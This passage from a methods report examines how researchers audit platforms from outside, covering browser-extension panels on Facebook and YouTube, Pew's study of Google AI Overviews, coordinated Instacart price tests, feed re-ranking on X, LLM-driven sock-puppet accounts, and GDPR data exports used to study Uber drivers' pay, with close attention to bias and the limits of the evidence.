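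The job ads show why pooling helps, since a woman can't notice an ad that never reaches her, and a man who sees it has little reason to wonder who else did. But to protect volunteers, NYU did not record which user saw which ad, so researchers could not tell how often an advertiser reached the same person. Facebook later closed the researchers' accounts but took no action against the extension.

The Markup studied ordinary Facebook feeds with a paid panel in a project called Citizen Browser. Its software was a desktop program that worked similarly to a browser extension. Panelists logged in to Facebook once, in a browser the program controlled. The program then opened their home page and their suggested groups and pages one to three times a day and saved copies. It did not track what panelists did on Facebook. Automatic filters removed names, photos and comments before any journalist saw the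 data.

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup compared the news about it in the feeds of Trump voters and Biden voters. Very few stories had reached both groups. Facebook may have ranked stories differently for them, but the two groups also tend to have different friends and follow different pages. Citizen Browser couldn't separate these causes. The Markup later built a tool for viewing such groups' feeds side by side, and its article *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) warned readers not to treat the differences as proof.

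Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that the panel's data also showed Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. This result was easier to interpret because a few clear cases are enough to disprove a claim that something has stopped, even if the panel is unrepresentative.

### Videos people regret watching

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, asked volunteers to judge what was harmful. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed its RegretsReporter extension. A volunteer who regretted watching a YouTube video could click a button and fill in a short form. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla could calculate the rate of reported regrets, which it couldn't do with an ordinary complaints page.

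Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) analysed 3,362 reports from 1,662 of the volunteers. Mozilla chose not to define "regret". Research assistants examined 1,141 of the reports and judged that about 12 per cent of the videos broke YouTube's own rules on what it hosts or recommends. The other reports may still describe bad experiences, so the rate of regret does not measure how often videos broke the rules.

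Mozilla concluded that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was disproportionately responsible for the videos volunteers reported, noting that 71 per cent of reports concerned recommended videos. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for at least 70 per cent of viewing time. The reporting rates are better evidence, since volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through a recommendation, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached through a search. However, people may be more willing to report a video they did not ask for, which could explain some of the difference.

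### Testing the gap between language groups

In countries where English was the main language, Mozilla's volunteers reported 11.0 of every 10,000 videos they watched. In other countries they reported 17.5, about 60 per cent more. Mozilla took this as a sign that YouTube had a bigger problem outside English-speaking markets. That is plausible, since YouTube had first introduced its measures against borderline videos in the US and other English-speaking countries. But several other factors could also explain the difference.

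Chance probably does not explain the difference. Mozilla gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of 10.4 to 11.7 and 16.8 to 18.3. These are about as narrow as they would be if every report came from a different person. But even after Mozilla excluded two people who had filed 231 and 109 reports, one remaining volunteer had filed 65 and another 53. Allowing for repeat reporters might double the width of the intervals, but they would still not overlap.

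Reporting habits are much harder to rule out. If 1 per cent of videos were regrettable everywhere, and volunteers reported 11 per cent of these in English-speaking countries and 17.5 per cent elsewhere, the results would match Mozilla's exactly. Volunteers probably did leave most bad videos unreported. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. If about 12 per cent of Mozilla's reports concerned such videos, volunteers reported them in only about 2 of every 10,000 views. Unless volunteers saw far fewer such videos than other users, a moderate difference in how often people reported them could explain the whole gap. Mozilla mentioned cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation.

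Differences in how much people watched could also affect the rate. Some volunteers may send a report or two soon after installing the extension and then lose interest, however much they watch. If volunteers everywhere sent the same number of reports, but those in English-speaking countries watched 60 per cent more videos, the rate elsewhere would be 60 per cent higher. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. This limits the problem, but heavy viewers still add more to the denominator during those 56 days.

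The volunteers may also have differed in age, politics or reasons for joining. RegretsReporter stored no personal data, so Mozilla could not adjust for this. The main comparison also grouped volunteers by country rather than language. Mozilla worked out each volunteer's country from their internet address, so someone in Germany who watched only English videos counted as part of the non-English group. A separate comparison used the language of the videos that the research assistants thought YouTube should not host or recommend. Of these, 36 per cent of the non-English videos concerned the pandemic, compared with 14 per cent of the English ones, but there were only about 140 videos in total.

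To find out whether YouTube really recommended worse videos outside English-speaking countries, researchers would need to judge a random sample of recommendations from both groups of countries, including the ones nobody reported. RegretsReporter could not provide such a sample because, to protect privacy, it recorded unreported videos only when a volunteer chose to send the last few pages they had visited before a reported one.

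### Following recommendations automatically

TubeCapture collected recommendations itself, so its data did not depend on people's reporting habits. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) used this extension to study false claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. For nine days, it worked in the background of 99 Americans' browsers, logged in to their YouTube accounts. It ran 88 searches about the election and played 45 videos, of which 15 supported the fraud claims, 15 opposed them and 15 were neutral. After each video, it followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion five times in a row. It did the same in an incognito window, where YouTube does not personalise its results.

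The search results were nearly the same in both windows and leaned against the fraud claims for 84 of the 88 searches. The "up next" suggestions differed greatly between the windows, but the amount of misinformation in them did not differ significantly. The starting video mattered more. Videos that supported the fraud claims led to more suggestions containing misinformation than neutral videos did, although such suggestions remained rare.

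Because videos supporting the fraud claims were rare, these results are sensitive to classification errors. Juneja and colleagues collected about 47,000 videos and used a classifier that was right 91 per cent of the time. It labelled 431 videos as supporting the claims and about 43,000 as irrelevant. If it had mistaken 1 per cent of the irrelevant videos for supporting ones, those errors would account for roughly all 431. The extension also played videos that its users might never have chosen, so it measured what YouTube would offer people who watched those videos, not how much misinformation users came across in ordinary use.

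### AI summaries in search results

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages. Publishers blamed the summaries for a fall in visits to their websites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tested this with a month of browsing data from 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. The participants belonged to a panel recruited from a sample of addresses.

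In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 per cent of these produced an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

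Pew's software recorded the addresses of pages but not their contents, so the researchers repeated every search in April to see which ones produced a summary. Some panelists may have seen a different summary in March, or none, so nobody knows exactly what text they read. If these mismatches were random, they would tend to make the difference in clicks look smaller than it was.

It is also unclear whether the summaries caused the drop in clicks. They appeared much more often for questions and long searches, and someone who only wants to know a bridge's height may not click on anything, with or without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for the length and wording of searches and for each panelist's general habits. The difference in clicks remained, but they wrote that observational data could not support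 a causal claim. Their controls account for the form of a search better than for the person's purpose.

Google rejected the study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The searches came from only 900 people, but Google has records of all its users' searches and could settle the dispute by publishing comparable figures.

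Fewer clicks hurt publishers, but they harm the person searching only if the summary is wrong or leaves out something important. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the websites cited in the summaries were generally more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, although 29.8 per cent of the cited sites did not appear among those results. To find out whether people are relying on bad summaries, researchers need both the summary's text and the reader's behaviour. Newer extensions can record both. *SearchLog* (2026) describes one for laboratory studies that saves the AI summary along with searches and clicks, and GESIS Surf's copies of whole pages could serve the same purpose in everyday browsing.

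Browsing records contain even less information about chatbots. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) inferred what people used ChatGPT for from the websites they visited in the minutes before and after. Someone who visits a pharmacy's website straight after using ChatGPT may have asked about a medicine, but a list of web addresses doesn't show what ChatGPT told them.

### Volunteers and paid panels

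By paying participants, researchers can recruit people who have no particular complaint about a platform. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues offered extra payment to respondents in a survey of 4,000 Americans, and 1,181 installed an extension that saved copies of the YouTube pages they viewed. These copies included the lists of recommended videos, so the researchers could count recommendations that nobody had clicked on or complained about.

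Chen and colleagues' study ran from July to December 2020, mostly overlapping with Mozilla's, and its findings were more reassuring. It used experts' lists to identify "alternative" and extremist channels. Only 3 per cent of participants who did not already subscribe to such a channel watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels, often through subscriptions or links from other sites.

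The two studies are compatible because Mozilla's volunteers in any country could report any video, while Chen and colleagues counted US viewers of particular channels.

| Study | Who took part | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 37,380 unpaid volunteers in 190 countries | Videos they reported, and how many they watched |
| The Markup | More than 1,000 paid US panelists | Facebook home pages and suggestions |
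| Chen and colleagues | 1,181 paid US survey respondents | YouTube pages they viewed, with recommendations |
| Juneja and colleagues | 99 Americans found through Twitter and a crowdwork site | Results of preset searches and videos |
| Pew Research Center | 900 members of a US panel | Addresses of pages they visited |

Participation bias also affects paid panels. About 95 per cent of the people The Markup approached never completed registration, many because they did not trust the software. In the resulting panel, 61 per cent had voted for Biden and 28 per cent for Trump, compared with 51 and 47 per cent of the national vote. Uptake was higher in Chen and colleagues' study, where about 30 per cent of those surveyed installed the extension. The study also had survey answers from people who did not install it, which makes it easier to see how the two groups differ.

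Unpaid volunteers are more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. Mozilla's volunteers sent reports from 91 countries and could point out kinds of harmful video that no researcher had thought to look for. A paid panel that broad would be expensive. However, an unpaid project depends on people staying interested, and Ad Observer's Firefox page now lists only 556 users.

### Why exposure does not establish harm

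Even a perfect record of what appeared on people's screens would leave out most of what matters about harm. Someone may scroll past a video without noticing it, or watch it to mock it. If the video does change what they believe or how they treat other people, most of the effects happen outside the browser.

Linking the records to surveys helps, but it doesn't establish whether the videos changed people's attitudes. Chen and colleagues had measures of resentment from 2018 for most of their participants, so videos watched in 2020 can't have caused the resentment recorded then. But videos watched before 2018 might have, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that susceptible people may already have been radicalised before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. Resentful people may also have sought out videos that suited them.

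Surveying people again later would show whether heavy viewers had become more resentful than light viewers. But whatever led them to the videos could also have changed their attitudes. A stronger test is to have the extension change the page for a random half of the volunteers, for example by hiding certain recommendations, and then compare the two halves.

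## Coordinated tests and randomised experiments with volunteers

Researchers can learn a lot before changing anything on the page by having volunteers all make the same request at the same time. These coordinated tests are especially useful for studying prices, because customers rarely see what others pay.

### Why everyone asks at once

Suppose two neighbours buy eggs through the same grocery app, and one pays 80 cents more. They may have ordered on different days or from different branches, or one of them may have picked larger eggs. If they both add the same box from the same branch to their baskets at the same moment and still see different prices, then the app is showing different prices to different accounts, unless one of them made a mistake.

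With more shoppers, the test is also informative when all the prices match. If a platform assigns two prices at random with equal probability, ten shoppers all see the same price only when all ten get the first price or all ten get the second. The chance of that is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%

Ten matching prices therefore make an even split very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a lopsided one. If 1 shopper in 10 gets a higher price, ten shoppers will all see the ordinary price about 35 per cent of the time, and it takes about 30 shoppers to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the platform assigns each shopper separately. If it set prices by home city, ten volunteers from one city would see the same price even if prices differed widely between cities.

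Differing prices are easier to interpret. Two different confirmed prices for the same box of eggs show that not everyone pays the same, even if the two shoppers are unusual.

### The Instacart study

Instacart is a US company through which people order groceries from local shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment and that each shopper saw only "negligible" price changes, but that the data added up across a network of shops. The cost to shoppers could add up in the same way without any of them noticing.

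Groundwork Collaborative, a US think tank, ran five tests of prices on Instacart in September 2025 with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the media non-profit More Perfect Union. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, selected a particular shop and, with the researchers' help, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They chose to collect the order or gave the shop's address for delivery, so that delivery distance could not affect prices. They then took screenshots and answered questions about themselves, without buying anything. In the fifth test, volunteers did the same together in a conference room in Washington, DC, with similar results.

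The study's headline figure of 437 volunteers includes everyone who sent in data across all five tests, but its findings are based on 193 of them, 179 from the four online tests and 14 from the conference room. The researchers discarded the other volunteers' data because it was incomplete or showed, for example, the wrong size of cereal box or the wrong branch of a shop. The online tests, which covered shops in four cities, therefore averaged about 45 usable participants each. The one in Seattle had 39, according to Scripps News. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at four more chains, but the main figures do not include this check.

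Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 per cent of the items tested. A dozen eggs at one Washington shop had five prices at once, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among items whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. Whole baskets varied less in price, because a shopper who saw a high price for one item sometimes saw a low price for another.

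| Shop | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, DC | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, DC | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

At the Saint Paul shop, nearly all the volunteers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Volunteers' mistakes can't explain this pattern, because random errors would not produce matching baskets. Nor can a single price change during the call, which would have produced two groups at most.

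The screenshots also showed that some shoppers saw a bigger discount than others on an identical price, which a comparison of prices alone would have missed. Every shopper at one Washington shop saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others.

### What the $1,200 estimate assumes

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It multiplied Instacart's figure for a year's groceries for four adults, $17,424, by a 7 per cent difference in basket totals. The 7 per cent appears to be the average gap between the lowest and highest totals, though the figures in the table give 6.3 per cent.

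The estimate compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. It also assumes that the household buys all its groceries through Instacart, from shops that run similar tests all year. If the software reassigned customers at random for every order, their high and low totals would partly cancel out. In North Canton, nearly 63 per cent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average total was about 2 per cent above the lowest. That difference would come to about $350 over a year.

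Even $350 may be too high, because people might have paid more than the lowest price without the experiment. Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price, while some saw a higher or lower one. Two of the investigators replied in *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) that 92 per cent of shoppers saw more than the lowest price. That figure comes from Seattle, where about three of the 39 shoppers got the lowest total. It doesn't contradict Instacart, since the standard price could have been one of the higher ones. For one box of crackers there, 62 per cent of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89, which may well have been the standard price.

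However, the experiments could have cost shoppers money in a way the study could not measure. Instacart advertised that Eversight's software could raise a shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. If a shop used the results to find an item whose price it could safely raise, then raised it for everyone, the volunteers in a later test would all see the same price.

### Random prices or personal ones

Instacart did not dispute that it had shown people different prices, but it wrote in its reply that it had assigned customers to groups at random, based on product category and store location. It also wrote that neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or behavioural information to set online item prices.

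The researchers found nothing that contradicted this when they compared prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically significant. But the study had too few participants to rule out modest differences. If basket totals varied as much elsewhere as in North Canton, a comparison of two equal halves of the 193 participants would have had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it was about 1 per cent or more. A smaller difference could still cost the household in the estimate more than $100 a year. The study could have missed a larger gap for a minority group.

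The researchers also lacked much of the information that a company could use to personalise prices. They did not ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, and they could not see what Instacart knew about each customer. Some volunteers opened accounts just for the test, so Instacart had little or no purchase history for them. Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight describe using purchase history, household size and income. Instacart told them that the patents use broad language to keep options open. Patents show what a company has considered doing, so they are weak evidence of what it did in September 2025.

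Repeating the test with the same people would also not have shown whether the software used their personal data. It might have put someone in the most expensive group every time because of that data, or it might have assigned them there at random once and kept them there. Companies often fix random assignments in this way so that customers don't see prices keep changing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the company's assignment records or an experiment that changes one personal detail at a time.

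### After the study

The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, so that two families ordering the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that retailers had been able to buy the tests since 2023 and that Instacart declined to say how many customers had been affected. Tests of discounts and promotions continue, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, so a shopper could still get a better offer than a neighbour.

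Reuters reported in December that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, had opened an investigation into Instacart, but the FTC would not confirm it. Instacart agreed that month to refund customers $60 million in an unrelated case about delivery fees and subscriptions. In January 2026 the New York Attorney General asked Instacart for details of its pricing, under a new state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. A congressional committee wrote to the company in March, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson* (2026).

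In August the FTC proposed a policy that bears on the question the volunteers could not answer. Under it, setting prices from personal data without telling customers would probably be unlawful wherever people expect everyone to pay the same. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) gives only examples that involve personal data, such as a grocer charging more for milk because a customer has several children. It does not discuss prices assigned at random.

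On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart, Target and seven other companies to document the data, tools and procedures behind their prices. Each has 45 days from receiving the order to reply. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) explains that this is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The study could still give the FTC the assignment records that the volunteers lacked.

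### Testing YouTube's buttons

When volunteers install a browser extension, researchers can do the random assignment themselves. Mozilla used this approach for its 2022 report *Does This Button Work?*, after people who had reported bad YouTube recommendations complained that telling YouTube to stop made little difference.

Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos on YouTube. The button looked the same to all volunteers, but its effect depended on the group to which Mozilla had randomly assigned them. In four groups, pressing it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In a control group it sent nothing, like a placebo in a drug trial. This let Mozilla compare volunteers who had all pressed the button, which matters because people who press a feedback button probably differ from people who don't.

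The study used data from 22,722 volunteers and more than 500 million recommendations. Research assistants compared pairs of videos, and Mozilla used their comparisons to train a classifier to identify recommendations similar to a video the volunteer had rejected. Mozilla then calculated how many of these recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Similar recommendations prevented |
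|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every ten recommendations similar to a rejected video that a volunteer would otherwise have received, about nine would still have appeared after they pressed YouTube's "Not interested" button. One person could hardly have discovered this alone, because they would not know how many such videos YouTube would have recommended if they had not pressed it.

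YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news of the war. But it does not explain the differences between the signals, and people who want to avoid a topic still have no effective way to say so.

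### Re-ranking feeds on X

Piccardi and colleagues measured how a feed affected the people reading it, whereas Mozilla had measured only what YouTube showed people. Their 2025 paper in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 US users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign.

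The participants agreed to install an extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model scored the posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for a randomly chosen group, and in a parallel experiment it moved them up. Each experiment had its own control group. The experiments did not need X's cooperation, and the participants kept their own accounts and followed the same people.

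Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2 points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more became about 2 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared the size of these shifts to roughly three years of change in the US population. Seeing more hostile posts also made people feel angrier and sadder.

A change of 2 points is far too small for anyone to notice in themselves, and it would normally be hard to detect even in a study of this size. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting it by comparing two groups once takes about 1,570 people per group. Most of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, so asking everyone for a rating beforehand reduces the number needed to about 300 per group if the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.9.

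The experiment provides good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's ranking made its users more hostile overall, since that would require comparing the normal feed with another way of ordering posts. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but the participants were Americans using X in a desktop browser at the height of an election campaign, so they may not be typical of X's users. A ten-day study also can't show whether the effect would grow, fade or level off over several years.

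### Simulated accounts

Some researchers avoid recruiting volunteers by running fake accounts, known as sock puppets. Older sock puppets followed fixed scripts, such as watching a set list of videos. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to choose each account's reactions to the content it was shown.

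Researchers wrote descriptions of 14 imaginary Americans, based on census data and a survey of political types, and created 80 accounts on X for each. For 24 days starting on election day in November 2024, the accounts browsed X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. An AI model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

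Toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of the Following feed, and their share was 39 per cent higher in the For You feed. The share of right-leaning posts was also 23 per cent higher in the For You feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. The For You feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so these figures describe the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

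The study also tested how X responded to personal details. Each set of 80 accounts contained a baseline group of 20 and three other groups of 20, each giving X a different impression of the user's age, gender or location. The instructions to the language model stayed the same. Real volunteers can't provide this comparison, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in what they like and follow as well as in age.

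Changing these details had no statistically significant effect on average across all 14 characters, after correction for the number of tests. Morosini and colleagues then looked at each character separately and found 26 significant effects out of 252, when chance alone would produce about 13. Further tests on all the characters together also indicated real differences. The same change could increase a type of post for one character and reduce it for another, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The researchers treat the individual results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. But a pooled study can miss unequal treatment if it averages over people whom the system treats in opposite ways.

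Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents don't have to imitate people perfectly, as long as copies of the same character behave alike and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. This argument holds for comparisons between the copies, but it is weaker for estimates of the overall amount of toxic content, because the For You feed adapts to what an account does. The agents were told to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, and many real users are probably more passive. The researchers acknowledge that the model's tendencies could have influenced how much amplification they measured.

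All the accounts were also new. X may rely more on age or location when it has little other data about someone, so it may treat an account with ten years of activity differently. Real histories show what a system does with all the data it has gathered about a person. They also show which situations people actually encounter, whereas a simulated account shows only what would happen to someone who behaved as it did. Simulated accounts also have no feelings towards the other political party to measure, so they could not have replaced the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

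Researchers can combine real histories with controlled requests, as Juneja and colleagues did with their preset YouTube searches. A similar design could have tested Instacart's claim more directly. Simulated shoppers would need months of paid orders to build up a purchase history, but regular customers already have one. Each customer could fill the same basket at the same time from their usual account and from a new one. If prices were consistently higher or lower on the usual accounts, purely random assignment could not explain the difference. The researchers would have to stop Instacart from linking the two accounts through a shared device, address or payment card, and exclude ordinary offers for new customers.

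## Data exports, workers' pay records and data cooperatives

The Instacart volunteers could see their own prices but not the company's records of how it set them. In the EU and the UK, people have a legal right to ask a company for the data it holds about them, and the response sometimes includes data the company never shows on screen. Uber drivers have used this right to find out what their passengers paid.

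### The right to a copy

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The UK kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. The company must also tell them why it uses the data, how long it will keep it and who else receives it. It has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex.

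Article 20, on portability, entitles people to a machine-readable file of the data they provided, including records of their activity, which they can take to another service. It doesn't cover the scores or conclusions a company has derived from that data, so someone investigating how a company scores its customers would need Article 15.

Many online services answer requests for personal data with an export that users can order from their account settings. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people donated data from their ChatGPT exports. The main file in an export contains every message and reply, with the time and the model used. Other files contain profile details, ratings of replies, shared conversations and uploads. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations and smaller sums for optional files, and did not collect the profile file. They obtained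 about 825,000 exchanges. Half the donors lived in the US, where the GDPR does not generally apply, but OpenAI offers the export there too. Donors needed at least 100 conversations to take part, so the data provides little information about light users.

### What exports leave out

An export contains what the company chose to put in it, and donors usually have no way of checking what is missing. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, tested the exports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube by running automated accounts through nearly 30 viewing sessions on each platform and comparing their own logs of the videos with the exported files. TikTok's file was complete and YouTube's was 99.5 per cent complete. Instagram's omitted videos watched in its Reels feed, although it listed the account's "likes" of them.

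The files also covered different periods. YouTube gave users their entire viewing history, while Instagram gave two weeks at most. Among 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of history and others about 455. If researchers counted the harmful videos in each file, people in the second group would appear to have seen two and a half times as many. To avoid this, the researchers would have to compare the same number of days for everyone and discard much of the longer histories.

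A second export of the same YouTube account's history lacked 12 per cent of the entries in an earlier one. Most of the missing entries were ads, and the rest were videos that were no longer on the platform. A study of harmful videos could therefore miss the worst ones if YouTube had taken them down before the donor requested the file. None of the three companies included the criteria advertisers had used to target people, so the files could not show why someone saw an ad. TikTok's files also did not label ads, so only the other two companies' files could show which ads someone saw.

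Companies can sometimes refuse a request for personal data. In March 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a man who had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. Under its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. The company must prove the abuse, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls a high burden in *CJEU*. The ruling should not affect people who want to donate their data to research, or drivers who want evidence about their pay.

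A proposed amendment to the GDPR might affect both. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that it would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests that are not exclusively about data protection. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed their position on the wider package of changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the changes must still be negotiated between the EU institutions, so the amendment is not yet law.

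### Turning drivers' files into a dataset

The largest study of this kind concerns Uber. For years the company paid its UK drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its share varies. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and forbids them to ask.

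For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data. Drivers authorised the organisation in writing to make access requests for them. The study used data from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber's response to each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of its systems. The researchers used Uber's own guide to work out what the columns meant, then checked their reading against drivers' weekly statements. To calculate Uber's share of a fare, they matched the fare in one table with the driver's pay in another by time, because Uber supplied no trip number that linked the two. Software on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office cleaned and joined the files. The researchers received a version without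 names, in which a code replaced each driver's ID.

A column's meaning can also change without notice. The "original fare" column showed the passenger's price until February 2022, when Uber reorganised its payments after losing a case in the UK Supreme Court. For the next year it showed something else, and the separate commission charges no longer appeared. The researchers confirmed with drivers and passengers that the column then went back to showing the passenger's price. Because of this gap, they could not calculate Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing. Anyone who joined the tables without noticing the change would have found a sudden but false shift in Uber's share.

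Binns and colleagues report that requests for the files often led to complaints to regulators and the involvement of lawyers. They advise researchers to work with a specialist organisation.

### Pay and Uber's share after dynamic pricing

A driver's hourly pay depends on which time counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld its view. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition but £15.98 on the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

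| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share for the median driver | 25% | 29% |

The two pay rows compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting counts as work and by 3 per cent if it does not. The first fall is larger because drivers spent more time waiting. In most months from 2023, they spent more time waiting than driving passengers.

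Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation with the retail prices index, which the UK's statistics office discourages using because it tends to overstate inflation. If the index overstated inflation by 3 percentage points over this period, the 3 per cent fall would disappear, but most of the 14 per cent fall would remain.

Uber had told the press that its share of fares was stable. Its average share was, but the share varied widely between trips. Uber kept more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to keep a larger share of more expensive fares, so averaging the percentages from each trip understates its share of the total. For example, if Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare, the average is 25 per cent, but it keeps £13 of the £40 total, or 32.5 per cent.

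This helps explain how Uber's takings rose without a rise in its average share. After paying drivers, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour they spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, an increase of 38 per cent. But the paper mentions no inflation adjustment, and UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods. If the amounts are unadjusted, the real increase would be nearer 15 per cent.

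#### Who was in the sample

Average pay can fall just because different people are driving. To rule this out, Binns and colleagues looked at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Their hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, apparently before adjusting for inflation. Of the 114, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Chance differences between drivers are very unlikely to explain such a lopsided split, but something that affected all of them, such as an influx of new drivers, could.

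Following the same people does not remove participation bias. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that, among the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, those who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. Uber's responses arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing had spread across the country, so drivers whose pay had just fallen had an extra reason to ask for their data. This would exaggerate the average fall in pay.

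Binns and colleagues checked the sample against official figures and describe it as slightly younger, though 58 per cent were under 40, compared with 32 per cent of London's private-hire drivers in general. The sample is much closer to Uber drivers, 52 per cent of whom were under 40 according to a 2019 study with access to Uber's own records. But a driver's age and sex are weak evidence of whether they had a grievance.

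The study also can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, as its authors say, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. London got dynamic pricing before other regions, which might have allowed a comparison, but Uber did not announce when each region switched. The findings on Uber's share are firmer, since under dynamic pricing that share varies from trip to trip by definition.

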